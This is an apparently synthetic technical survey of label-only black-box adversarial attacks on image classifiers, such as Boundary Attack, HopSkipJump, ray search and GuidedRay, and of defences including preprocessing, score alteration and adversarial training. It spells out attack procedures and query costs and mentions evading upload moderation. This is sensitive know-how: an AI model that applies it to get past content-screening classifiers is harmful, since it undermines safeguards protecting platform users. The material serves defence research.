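# How input restrictions and altered outputs affect decision-based black-box attacks on classifiers

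## What the attacker can see and what the defender can change

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and an attacker can make them return a wrong label by changing the pixel values slightly, often by too little for anyone to see. Researchers have studied this weakness since about 2013. A picture altered for this purpose is called an adversarial example. The weakness matters most where a classifier is used as a safeguard, such as when a social media site screens uploads for prohibited images.

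Someone who has a copy of the network can calculate which pixels to change. An outsider normally has to submit pictures and learn from the answers. Each submission is a query, and an attack made without seeing inside the network is a black-box attack. Some black-box attackers train a substitute network and hope that pictures that fool it will also fool the original, in which case they may need no queries. The others depend on the classifier's answers, so its operator can try to hinder them by altering those answers.

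### Labels, scores and the decision boundary

CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1, so one photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, describe a classifier as computing a score for each class, with the scores adding up to 1, and then returning the class with the highest score as the label.

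Suppose that a photograph gets 0.70 for "cat", 0.20 for "dog" and 0.10 for the other eight classes together. The label is "cat". The margin is the score of that label minus the highest score of any other, here 0.50. In symbols, with s(x, k) for the score of class k on input x, and c for the original label:

M(x) = s(x, c) − the largest s(x, k) among the classes k other than c

An attacker then alters some pixels, and the scores move to 0.46 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog". The margin has shrunk to 0.01, but the label is still "cat". After a slightly larger alteration, the two scores swap, so the margin is −0.01 and the label is "dog". The label changes where the margin crosses zero, and the inputs at which this happens make up the decision boundary. In every attack of this type, the attacker tries to cross that boundary while staying close to the original photograph.

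Distortion usually means the Euclidean distance between the pixel values of the original image and those of the altered one, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright report that their attack reached a median distortion of 0.56 against one CIFAR-10 classifier after 1,000 queries per image. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, that is a change of about 0.01 each, or less than 3 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files. Other studies measure the largest change to any single value instead, so their figures can't be compared directly with Euclidean distances.

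### The attack as a search

An attacker therefore has a search problem with three ingredients: a set of inputs that the system accepts, an objective, and an answer to each query. The usual statement is

minimise the distance between x′ and x, subject to label(x′) ≠ c

where x is the original and x′ ranges over valid pictures. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, as here. A targeted attack insists on a particular one, which is harder and takes more queries. The query budget is the number of inputs the attacker can submit before the attack counts as failed.

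Many studies instead fix a maximum distortion and look for any wrong label within it. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a software benchmark that includes 29 query-based attacks, uses the minimum-distance form for attackers who see only labels and the fixed-distortion form for attackers who also see scores. With labels alone, the attacker starts from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong, such as the original with heavy noise added or a photograph from another class, and moves towards the original while the label stays wrong. An attacker who also sees scores starts at the original and moves away from it until the label changes.

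### What one answer is worth

The starting points differ because the feedback differs. In a score-based attack, the classifier returns its confidence scores, so the attacker can compute the margin after every query. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the greedy rule that such attacks follow, which is to submit a candidate and keep it only if its margin is lower than the best so far. In the cat example, a change that takes the margin from 0.50 to 0.49 doesn't change the label, but the attacker learns that the step helped. According to the same paper, these attacks can halve a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy within 100 queries while changing no pixel value by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale.

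A decision-based attacker, who sees only the label, would have seen "cat" both times. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, plot the score-based and label-only losses for a small network. The score-based loss is a continuous surface whose slope an attacker can follow. The label-only loss is a step function, flat everywhere except at the boundary, so an attacker who estimates its slope from small changes to the input gets zero.

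If the attacker can learn only whether an input still gets its original label, each answer gives at most one bit of information on average, and a full bit only when both answers are equally likely. When the label has a one in a hundred chance of changing, the average is about 0.08 bits, so queries deep inside the original label's region give the attacker almost no information. Label-only attackers therefore concentrate their effort close to the boundary, where a small random step may land on either side.

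An attacker who gets only one bit per query can combine the answers to measure a distance. Cheng and colleagues choose a direction in pixel space and find the distance to the boundary along it by binary search. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of its original length. The distance usually varies smoothly with the direction, so the attacker can adjust the direction to minimise it. Each value takes several queries, whereas an attacker who sees scores needs only one.

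The size of the gap depends on which attacks are compared. Chen, Huang and colleagues put it at dozens of queries with scores against thousands without. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), which proposes a defence against both types, gives a range of hundreds to thousands of queries for a successful query-based attack in general. More information also does not guarantee a better attack. In *SoK* (2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues ran targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries against a classifier that returned its top label and that label's confidence. The attack they had adapted to use the confidence value mostly did worse than an existing attack that ignored it.

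Researchers disagree about which setting is realistic. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which introduced the term, argued that neither the network's details nor its scores are available in most real applications. Chen, Huang and colleagues counter that a deployed classifier has to signal when it may be wrong, so it will return confidence scores and attackers will seldom have to do without them. Suya and colleagues find both extremes less typical than a middle case in which a commercial service returns scores for a few top classes. Their example of label-only access is a face-recognition system that answers only "match" or "no match".

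### Where a defender can act

A defender can intervene at several points between the submitted picture and the returned answer without retraining the network. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) give a compact notation for two of them in *Dashed Line Defense*. They call the margin a loss because the attacker tries to reduce it, and they distinguish the true loss from the one the attacker observes.

Preprocessing: M_obs(x) = M(t(x))

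Postprocessing: M_obs(x) = g(M(x))

In preprocessing, the operator applies a transformation t to the picture before the classifier scores it, so the attacker observes the true loss of the transformed picture rather than the submitted one. Many systems apply such transformations, including resizing, cropping, compression and rounding, for ordinary engineering reasons. They affect an attack through invariance, meaning that different submitted pictures become the same picture after t. If the system rounds to 8 bits, the pixel values 0.400 and 0.401 both become 102 out of 255. An attacker who submits both versions gets the same answer twice and wastes a query. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) attribute most of the trouble that preprocessors cause for label-only attacks to such wasted queries.

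In postprocessing, the classifier receives the picture as submitted, and the operator then alters the scores with a function g. This is meant to mislead attackers who change the picture step by step to reduce the margin. Designers of these defences usually want a label-preserving score change, meaning that the class with the highest score stays the same.

The operator can also randomise the transformation t or the function g from one query to the next, so the same picture may get different answers. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, list noise on the input, noise on the output and random rescaling of the scores as existing variants. They object that an attacker can average out the randomness by sending more queries.

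Unlike altering outputs, limiting which queries get an answer leaves every answer given as the classifier's true output. The simplest form is a rate limit. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright noted in 2019 that Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests a minute. History-based detection is more selective. The operator stores past queries and acts when new ones resemble them too closely, because black-box attacks tend to produce long runs of near-identical images. *Query Provenance Analysis* and the earlier *Blacklight* (2020) propose systems of this type.

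These choices affect honest users differently, because changing the input can change the label, while a label-preserving change to the scores cannot. Fu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that an undefended network had classified correctly. With random noise added to the input, the network still classified 97.4% of them correctly at the weaker setting and 95.8% at the stronger one. With the score-altering defences, it classified all 1,000 correctly.

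### Three measures of effect

A defence can lower the attacker's success rate within a budget, increase the number of queries needed for the same result, or increase the final distortion. Papers often report one of these effects, and readers mistake it for another.

The success rate is the share of images that the attacker gets the classifier to mislabel within a set distortion limit and query budget. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright convert it into accuracy under attack by multiplying the original accuracy by one minus the success rate. If a classifier is 92% accurate and an attack succeeds on 70% of images, its accuracy under attack is about 28%. This figure applies to one query budget and one distortion limit, and can be quite different at others.

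Counting queries requires a fixed goal. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) set the goal at a median Euclidean distortion of 10 on ImageNet photographs. The original label-only method, Boundary Attack, needed a median of 4,555 queries to reach it, and HopSkipJumpAttack needed 1,752. If a study averages query counts only over successful attacks, a defence can appear to reduce the number of queries an attack needs, because the images that would have taken the most queries are left out.

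The distortion that remains after a long attack is a separate matter from the attack's speed. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright report that, on CIFAR-10, the same two attacks differed fivefold in median distortion after 1,000 queries, with 2.78 for Boundary Attack and 0.56 for HopSkipJumpAttack. After 20,000 queries, the figures were 0.27 and 0.13. Most of the early gap arose because Boundary Attack was slower to reduce distortion. A defence that only slows an attack down would likewise look impressive at a small query budget but much less so at a large one.

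Sitawarin and colleagues found that a standard label-only attack reached an average distortion of 3.7 against an ImageNet classifier alone and 28.5 against the same classifier behind a single preprocessor. When they ran one attack for longer against two systems with preprocessors, its distortion levelled off after around 10,000 queries and stayed above what an attack designed around the preprocessor achieved.

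Even a correct count of queries may misstate what an attack costs. A flagged query is one that the system classifies as bad, and on a moderated website it can lead to a suspended account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore write the cost as

cost = (total queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × cost of a flag)

By this measure, the two attacks on ImageNet differ more than they do in their totals, with 3,843 flagged queries for Boundary Attack and 953 for HopSkipJumpAttack. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that attacks designed to avoid flags can send millions of harmless-looking queries for every hundred flagged ones, and that these also have a cost. The formula includes a base cost for them, but Debenedetti and colleagues often set it to zero when they compared attacks, so the objection is valid for their comparisons.

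### Moving the boundary and hiding it

Adversarial training moves the classifier's decision boundary. The developer adds adversarial examples to the training data, and if the training works, the nearest misclassified picture is further from the original. Even an attacker with unlimited queries then has to change the picture more. Other defences leave the boundary where it was and make it harder to find. Chen, Huang and colleagues accept that their altered scores do not improve worst-case robustness, the classifier's resistance to an attacker who knows everything about it. They argue for the defence on the grounds that real attackers know only what the system returns.

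Preprocessors are less clear-cut, because the attacker faces the transformation and the classifier together, and their combined boundary may lie nearer to the original picture or further away. In one test by Sitawarin and colleagues, cropping each picture from 256 pixels square to 224 raised the average distortion that HopSkipJumpAttack reached from 3.6 to 4.2. They then gave the attack knowledge of the crop, so that it left the discarded border unchanged, and the average returned to 3.6. The increase had come from distorting pixels that the classifier never received, not from a more distant boundary.

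A defence-aware attack, one redesigned with knowledge of the defence, is the practical way to find out which of the two has happened. If it achieves the same distortion as before the defence was added, the defence was hiding the boundary. If it fails, the result is inconclusive, because a better attack may still exist.

Score changes that preserve every label do not affect decision-based attacks, and no experiment is needed to show this. An attacker who submits the same queries gets the same answers, so all three measures are unchanged. Fu and colleagues say their own method "neither helps nor harms" against label-only attacks. In the extreme case, the defender withholds the scores altogether and g returns only the sign of the margin. An attacker who suspects that the scores are misleading can ignore them and use the labels alone, so any defence of this kind gains at most the difference in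 queries between score-based and label-only attacks.

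## Attacks that need only the label, 2017 to 2026

### The precedent in watermarking

A digital watermark is a faint pattern that a publisher hides in a picture or recording to mark ownership. A detector, which can be built into a media player, reports whether the pattern is there. Anyone who owns the player can alter a marked picture slightly, run the detector again, and repeat until it no longer finds the watermark. Cox and Linnartz described attacks of this type in 1997, twenty years before the term "decision-based attack" appeared. In *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*, Linnartz and van Dijk (1998) wrote that such a detector reveals up to one bit of information per query, as in a label-only attack on a classifier.

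Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2018), in *Forgotten Siblings*, showed that attacks on classifiers and attacks on digital watermarks solve the same mathematical problem, and that researchers in the two fields had worked on it in parallel without noticing. In both, the attacker wants the smallest change that moves an input across a boundary, and sees only which side each input is on. One watermarking attack, the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack, already estimated the slope and curvature of the boundary from yes-or-no answers. Quiring and colleagues pointed out that it would work on a classifier without modification.

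Watermark designers also tried to defend their detectors. An ordinary detector measures how strongly a picture's frequency coefficients correlate with the hidden pattern. An attacker can guess the signs of a few values in the pattern and enlarge the matching coefficients, and a correct guess raises the correlation. In *Randomized Detection for Spread-Spectrum Watermarking*, Venkatesan and Jakubowski (2005) had the detector compute the correlation on many random subsets of the coefficients and return the median. They used 500 subsets, each with 1.25% of the marked coefficients. Ten correct guesses pushed the average correlation high enough for detection but left the median near zero. Complete success took 64 to 128 correct guesses, and trying every combination of signs for only 32 coefficients would take about 4 billion queries. Quiring and colleagues report that later attackers got around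 this defence by replacing the randomised boundary with a fixed substitute and searching along that.

### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced the first label-only attack that worked on ImageNet classifiers without a substitute network. Their Boundary Attack is a random walk along the decision boundary. It starts from a picture of random noise that the classifier doesn't give the original label, or, for a targeted attack, from any picture of the target class. Each round has two parts:

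1. The attacker takes a small random step sideways, which changes the picture but keeps its distance from the original the same, and checks that the label is still wrong.
2. If it is, the attacker takes a small step towards the original and checks again. If the label is still wrong, the new picture replaces the old one.

The attacker adjusts the length of both kinds of step. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the local shape of the boundary, so the attacker shortens them. The walk ends when the steps towards the original have shrunk almost to nothing.

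The Boundary Attack's final images were about as close to the originals as those from attacks with full access to the network. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, its median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini–Wagner attack, both of which have full access. But the Boundary Attack used an average of 1.2 million queries per image, while DeepFool ran the network forwards 7 times and backwards 37 times. Most of the queries went into the last small reductions in distortion, and an attacker with a looser goal needs far fewer. Debenedetti and colleagues measured a median of 4,555 queries for a distortion of 10.

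Brendel and colleagues also tested the Boundary Attack against defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. A distilled network returns scores so close to 0 and 1 that their gradient almost vanishes, so gradient-based attacks have no usable direction. The Boundary Attack doesn't use gradients, and it still found adversarial examples for the distilled network on CIFAR-10. Their median squared change was 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ for the undistilled network. Brendel and colleagues call the two sizes fairly similar, although the distance, which is the square root of these figures, grew by about half. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it grew by 8%.

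Brendel and colleagues last tested the attack on two models from Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition over the internet. One model recognised more than 500 brands and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. Both returned confidence scores, but the researchers passed only the top name to the attack. They counted an attack as successful when Clarifai reported a different name or none, and they show five altered pictures for each model. Since the attack never used the scores, Clarifai could not have stopped it by withholding them.

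The test is weaker evidence of how easy such an attack is, because Brendel and colleagues chose the pictures themselves and give neither a success rate nor a query count for Clarifai. A few alterations were as small as those on ImageNet networks, but most were ten thousand to a hundred thousand times larger when measured by squared size, and some left slightly visible noise. The attack can also work without a label in the usual sense, using only a yes-or-no signal and one input that already produces the desired answer. On a moderated website, seeing whether an upload stays up might be enough.

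### One round of HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack wastes much of the information it gets from its queries. It discards any random step that restores the original label, even though that label shows which side of the boundary the point is on. In HopSkipJumpAttack, usually shortened to HopSkipJump, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright use the labels from both sides to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

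A round begins with a picture that has the wrong label. The attacker runs a binary search along the straight line between it and the original to find a point just on the wrong-label side of the boundary. The attacker then submits a batch of probes, copies of the picture at that point with tiny random changes. The attacker multiplies each change by +1 if the label is still wrong and by −1 if the original label has returned, then averages the results. The parts of the changes that run along the boundary tend to cancel, so the average points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the wrong-label region.

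The attacker then steps in that direction. In round t, the attacker first tries a step length equal to the current distortion divided by √t, then halves it until the label is wrong. The picture is now deeper inside the wrong-label region, so the next binary search can pull it closer to the original than before.

The first batch has 100 probes, and the batch in round t has 100√t, so 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds and 20,000 for about forty. The attacker can send all the probes in a batch at once because they don't depend on each other's answers, unlike in the Boundary Attack, where each query depends on the previous answer.

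Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared the attack with its two main predecessors on 100 ImageNet photographs, each 224 by 224 pixels. The table gives the median Euclidean distortion of untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 classifier.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Ray search of Cheng and colleagues | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
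| HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

HopSkipJump produced a smaller distortion after 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did after 20,000. On CIFAR-10, a version that minimises the largest change to any pixel value kept every change within 8 steps on the 0–255 scale for about 70% of images with 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack took 20,000 queries to match that.

### How the cost grows with the number of pixels

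Between 1,000 and 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median distortion fell by a factor of about 12 on ImageNet but only about 4 on CIFAR-10, where most of the reduction had already happened by 1,000 queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright found that the attack was still improving on ImageNet after 25,000 queries, and they suspected that the larger input size was the reason.

Suppose the attacker's image is exactly on the boundary, the boundary is flat nearby, and every label is correct. Let d be the number of pixel values and n the number of probes. The attacker draws each random change from a normal distribution, so its component in any direction has mean 0 and variance 1. The label depends only on the component perpendicular to the boundary, which is the direction the attacker wants to find.

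After the attacker multiplies each change by its sign, the component in the true direction is always positive, with a mean of √(2/π), or about 0.80. Over n probes, these components add up. In the other d − 1 directions, the components are as likely to be negative as positive, so they partly cancel, and their combined length grows only with the square root of n:

in the true direction: n × √(2/π)

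in all other directions together: √(n × (d − 1))

The quality of the estimate is the cosine of the angle between it and the true direction, which is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a useless one. Dividing the first length by the length of the whole sum gives

C ≈ 1 / √(1 + (π/2)(d − 1)/n)

and solving for n gives

n ≈ (π/2)(d − 1) × C² / (1 − C²)

Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derive a more general version in which wrong labels reduce the 0.80 and so increase the number of probes. Without such errors, the formula gives these numbers:

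| Cosine C | Probes for a 32 × 32 colour image (d = 3,072) | Probes for a 224 × 224 colour image (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49 | 2,390 |
| 0.2 | 201 | 9,850 |
| 0.5 | 1,610 | 78,800 |

The larger image has 49 times as many pixel values and needs 49 times as many probes. HopSkipJump's opening batch of 100 gives an expected cosine of about 0.14 on the small image and 0.02 on the large one. Image size has little effect on the binary search, which takes about 18 queries on the small image and 26 on the large one under Chen and colleagues' stopping rule.

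A cosine of 0.1 means that the estimate is 84 degrees away from the true direction, so most of the step goes sideways. The attack still makes progress, because even a slight move into the wrong-label region leaves room to pull the picture back towards the original. But the sideways movement adds distortion, so the step should be shorter when the estimate is poor. On a flat boundary with a small cosine, the largest possible reduction in squared distortion from one step is proportional to C², and therefore to n/d. Doubling the batch doubles the gain from a round, which is no better than running two rounds with the original batch, so dividing the probes differently doesn't remove the factor d.

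Real boundaries curve, so the estimate gets worse when the probes are too large. To limit this error, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright set the size of a probe to the current distortion divided by d. For an ImageNet photograph at a distortion of 10, such a probe changes a typical pixel value by less than a millionth of its range, and a system that rounds pixel values to 8 bits would erase the change. However, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the probes by several orders of magnitude and found that the attack still performed about as well on classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input.

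### Searching in fewer dimensions

In the formula, d is the number of dimensions in which the attacker searches, and the attacker is free to choose fewer than the picture has. Suppose that every probe comes from a smaller set of k dimensions, such as changes that vary smoothly across the picture. The attacker can then find only the part of the true direction that lies within those dimensions. If r is the length of that part, as a fraction of the whole, the cosine becomes

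C ≈ r / √(1 + (π/2)(k − 1)/n)

Choosing the dimensions at random doesn't help. A random tenth of the dimensions contains about a tenth of the squared length of the true direction, so the lower noise and the lost signal cancel out, at least for small cosines. The attacker gains only if the chosen dimensions contain more than a proportional share of that squared length.

For example, changes drawn on a 56 by 56 grid and enlarged to 224 by 224 have 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the total. If they held half of the squared length, a cosine of 0.1 would take about 300 probes instead of 2,390, but no number of probes could raise the cosine above 0.71. An attacker limited to few probes would stay far below that limit, but one who wants the smallest possible distortion may eventually have to return to the full space.

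Attackers have applied this idea in several ways. The Biased Boundary Attack draws its random steps from low frequencies and tilts them towards the gradient of a substitute network. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, who developed the competing HopSkipJump attack, say this significantly reduces queries but object that it depends on the substitute resembling the real classifier. QEBA, from 2020, keeps HopSkipJump's basic procedure but draws the probes from a smaller space. Its three variants use, respectively, enlarged small images, low frequencies, and the main directions found in the gradients of other networks.

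Bayesian optimisation needs such a restriction even more. The attacker fits a statistical model to the answers so far and uses it to choose the next query. This works well with few queries, but only when there are few variables. Attackers who use it with labels alone therefore search over a small number of low-frequency patterns.

SurFree, from 2021, leaves out the batch of probes. The attacker picks one random low-frequency direction at a time and looks for a closer boundary point in the plane that contains this direction, the original and the current picture. If the boundary is flat within that plane, the possible closest points lie on a circle, and a short search along it is enough. Each direction takes a few queries and brings a small gain, so the attacker can make progress without first getting a good estimate.

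A defender who narrows the set of inputs may make an attack easier. If a system shrinks every upload to 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker who knows this can search just 150,528 values, whatever the size of the upload. An attacker who doesn't know will waste queries on changes that the shrinking removes.

### Searching over rays

Researchers call the method of Cheng and colleagues ray search. The attacker looks for the direction in which the boundary is nearest to the original picture. A ray is a straight line from that picture, and g(θ) is the distance along the ray in direction θ to the first wrongly labelled picture. The attacker uses the yes-or-no answers to work out values of g, which standard methods can minimise.

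The attacker measures g, the distance to the boundary, for the starting direction by moving outwards in equal steps until the label changes, then running a binary search within the last step. Later measurements need fewer queries because a slightly altered direction usually meets the boundary at nearly the same distance. The attacker starts from the previous value, moves in or out by 1% at a time until the label changes, and finishes with a short binary search. To decide which way to turn the ray, the attacker repeats this for 20 random alterations and averages the slopes.

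Cheng and colleagues proved that, if g is smooth enough, the number of rounds needed to reach a nearly level point grows at most in proportion to d. The method also works on classifiers that have no gradient. They used it to attack gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small decision trees, with fewer than 30,000 queries.

On ImageNet, their attack reached an average distortion of 4.71 after about 127,000 queries, compared with 5.98 for the Boundary Attack after about 123,000. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright later found the Boundary Attack ahead after 20,000 queries, with a median distortion of 2.71 against 5.26. A few images with very large distortions can raise an average a great deal, so the ranking of two attacks can depend on whether averages or medians are compared, as well as on the query budget.

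The probe formula helps to explain why HopSkipJump overtook this first version. Measuring the exact slope in each random direction, rather than only its sign, raises the 0.80 in the derivation to 1. That reduces the number of directions needed by only 36%, but each measurement takes several queries. If each takes ten, 200 queries provide 20 slopes and a cosine of about 0.08 on a CIFAR-10 image. Using the same 200 queries for single-label probes at the boundary gives a cosine of about 0.20.

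Confidence scores save the same 36% for an attacker who is already at the boundary and can read the slope from them with one query per direction, if this attacker and the label-only attacker both probe at random. Most of the benefit of scores must therefore come from elsewhere, such as letting an attacker make progress far from the boundary, where the label never changes.

Sign-OPT, a 2020 successor to the method of Cheng and colleagues, still uses rays but checks only whether a changed direction is better or worse. This takes one query, in which the attacker submits the picture at the current best distance along the new ray. If the classifier mislabels this picture, the boundary on that ray is at least as close.

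RayS, also from 2020, gives up estimating slopes and restricts the directions instead. It is designed for attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel value. Full-access attacks under that limit often end with nearly every value changed by the maximum amount, up or down, so RayS considers only directions made of +1s and −1s. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, set out the procedure:

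1. Start with +1 for every pixel value, and find the distance to the boundary.
2. Flip the signs of the whole picture, then of each half, each quarter, and so on, one block at a time.
3. Keep a flip if it brings the boundary closer, and undo it otherwise.

There are 2^d possible directions, but the first seven stages test only 127 flips. Each flip changes a whole block, so the search starts very coarse and becomes finer only as the budget allows.

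### What ray search achieves in 2025 and 2026

Recent work improves the choice of direction in three ways. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) use gradients from substitute networks, called surrogate models. They estimate the true gradient within the small subspace spanned by these gradients and some random directions. By the probe formula, on a 224 by 224 image, a surrogate gradient with a cosine of only 0.1 to the true direction is as good as the result of 2,390 random probes. In their experiments on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the method needed significantly fewer queries than 11 existing attacks.

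*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents ARS-OPT, an attack that uses no outside suggestions. It adds momentum, a standard technique in which each step continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. The attacker estimates the slope at the direction where momentum is about to lead, instead of at the current one, so each estimate also builds on queries from earlier rounds. On the same two datasets, ARS-OPT was more query-efficient than 13 other attacks.

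Yuan and colleagues work on the search's starting point, which matters most in targeted attacks. After 20,000 queries on ImageNet, HopSkipJump reached a median distortion of 0.84 in untargeted attacks but 10.95 in targeted ones. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright attribute part of the difference to starting from an arbitrary image of the target class, which can leave the search stuck in a poor region.

In GuidedRay, the attacker subtracts the original image from a picture of the target class and uses only the signs of the differences as the search direction. On ImageNet, Yuan and colleagues found that 10.1% of such directions reached the target class, against 0.5% of directions from pictures of other classes. If a direction fails, the attacker adds noise to the target picture, or rotates, crops or recolours it, and tries the new signs. Each attempt uses one query. Once an attempt succeeds, the attacker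 continues with RayS.

An attack is more likely to find a working direction if it tries varied ones. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, sets of 200 directions that differed strongly from the first one contained a working direction in 98% of trials, compared with 73% for sets of near-copies.

The next table shows the share of targeted attacks that succeeded on undefended classifiers, with 1,000 images per dataset. Yuan and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNet, on a scale from 0 to 1. Bounce and the Tangent Attack also use the geometry of the boundary.

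| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 5,000 queries | ImageNet, 1,000 queries | ImageNet, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuidedRay | 31.3% | 81.0% | 24.6% | 40.2% |
| Bounce | 10.8% | 69.5% | 15.6% | 29.0% |
| HopSkipJump | 8.7% | 51.8% | 18.3% | 35.5% |
| Tangent Attack | 9.1% | 51.0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| RayS | 14.1% | 38.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Sign-OPT | 0.9% | 8.0% | 1.8% | 6.1% |

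At 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump's success rate against the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier is 8.7%, less than a third of GuidedRay's, so a defender who tested only with HopSkipJump would underestimate the risk. GuidedRay's lead is smaller at 5,000 queries, because the other attacks start slowly and have partly caught up by then. The ImageNet limit of 0.2 is generous, since it allows a change of 51 steps on the 0–255 scale, which is often easy to see.

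GuidedRay also needed fewer queries. To succeed on 30% of the images, it needed 951 queries on CIFAR-10 and 1,647 on ImageNet, while the best of the other attacks needed 2,133 and 4,043. The gap was much narrower on CIFAR-100, which has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. GuidedRay needed 4,824 queries there, and the best of the other attacks needed 5,679.

On CIFAR-10, RayS and GuidedRay had nearly equal median query counts (1,302 and 1,299.5), but these medians cover only successful attacks, and GuidedRay succeeded on more than twice as many images. RayS was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it started without an image of the target class. When Yuan and colleagues gave it one in a separate test, GuidedRay still had a pronounced lead.

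The attacker can do better still with more pictures of the target class. With 30 instead of one, GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet at 5,000 queries rose from 40.2% to 77.4%. Such pictures are usually easy to find, and collecting them takes few queries. Yuan and colleagues left out surrogate-based methods, such as Ma and colleagues' method, because they require extra resources, so the table doesn't show the best result available to an attacker who has a good surrogate.

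All of these attacks did far worse against classifiers with adversarial training, which moves the boundary further away. Yuan and colleagues tested two versions of this training on CIFAR-10 with the same limit of 0.03. GuidedRay succeeded 5.7% of the time against each version at 5,000 queries, down from 81.0% without a defence. None of the four other attacks they ran against these classifiers exceeded 1.3%.

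## Transforming the input before classification, 2017 to 2025

Adversarial training requires a developer to retrain the network. Transforming each picture before classification takes less work, because the operator only adds a step in front of the existing network. Researchers first proposed these transformations as defenses against attackers who could see inside the network, but most of the transformations failed to stop them. The transformations affect label-only attacks through a different mechanism.

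### The transformations and their cost

JPEG saves space by dividing a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describing each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounding the strength of each pattern, most heavily for the finest ones. Adversarial changes often consist of faint, fine variation, so compression may remove them. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) was an early test of this idea, on a network whose accuracy fell from 58% to 23% under a small adversarial change and to 11% under a larger one. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that compression could reverse much of the damage from the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) recommended using JPEG compression systematically as a defence, especially in ensembles.

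*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) compared JPEG compression with several alternatives. Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels. Total variation minimisation removes small differences between neighbouring pixels while keeping the main edges. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from patches of unaltered photographs. The simplest method crops and rescales the picture. In one experiment, the attacker had access to the network but not to the transformation. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG were weak defences even then, but with the other transformations, networks classified up to 50% of the adversarial pictures correctly.

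Attackers who could see both the network and the transformation did even better. Dong, Fu and colleagues explain in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that these defences deny attackers a usable gradient, but attackers can get past them by substituting an approximate one.

The transformations also reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. Dong and colleagues measured 78.0% for an undefended ImageNet network, 77.3% with JPEG compression and 61.8% with bit-depth reduction. On CIFAR-10, JPEG reduced accuracy from 92.6% to 80.9%. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026), strong JPEG compression of ImageNet photographs, at quality 25 out of 100, lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 67.3% to 54.7%. Milder compression avoids most of this loss but, according to the 2018 survey, often leaves too much of the adversarial change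 in place.

### How a preprocessor wastes queries

A label-only attacker never had a gradient to lose. Preprocessors hinder this attacker through invariance, which makes some probes redundant.

Rounding to 8 bits, which ordinary image files require, disrupts HopSkipJump. On a 224 by 224 photograph at a distortion of 10, the attack's standard probes change a typical pixel value by about 0.0000002, while the levels of an 8-bit image are 0.0039 apart. If the pixel values are spread evenly between levels, rounding cancels the change in all but about five of the 150,528 values and moves those five by a whole level. The label then depends on those five changes, but the attacker attributes it to the random changes in all the values, so an average over such probes is almost entirely noise.

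An attacker can reduce the problem without knowing its cause by adjusting the attack's settings. Sitawarin and colleagues found that HopSkipJump with its default settings reached an average distortion of 29.1 when inputs were rounded to 8 bits. Tuning its step size lowered this to 5.0, compared with 3.6 against the network without rounding.

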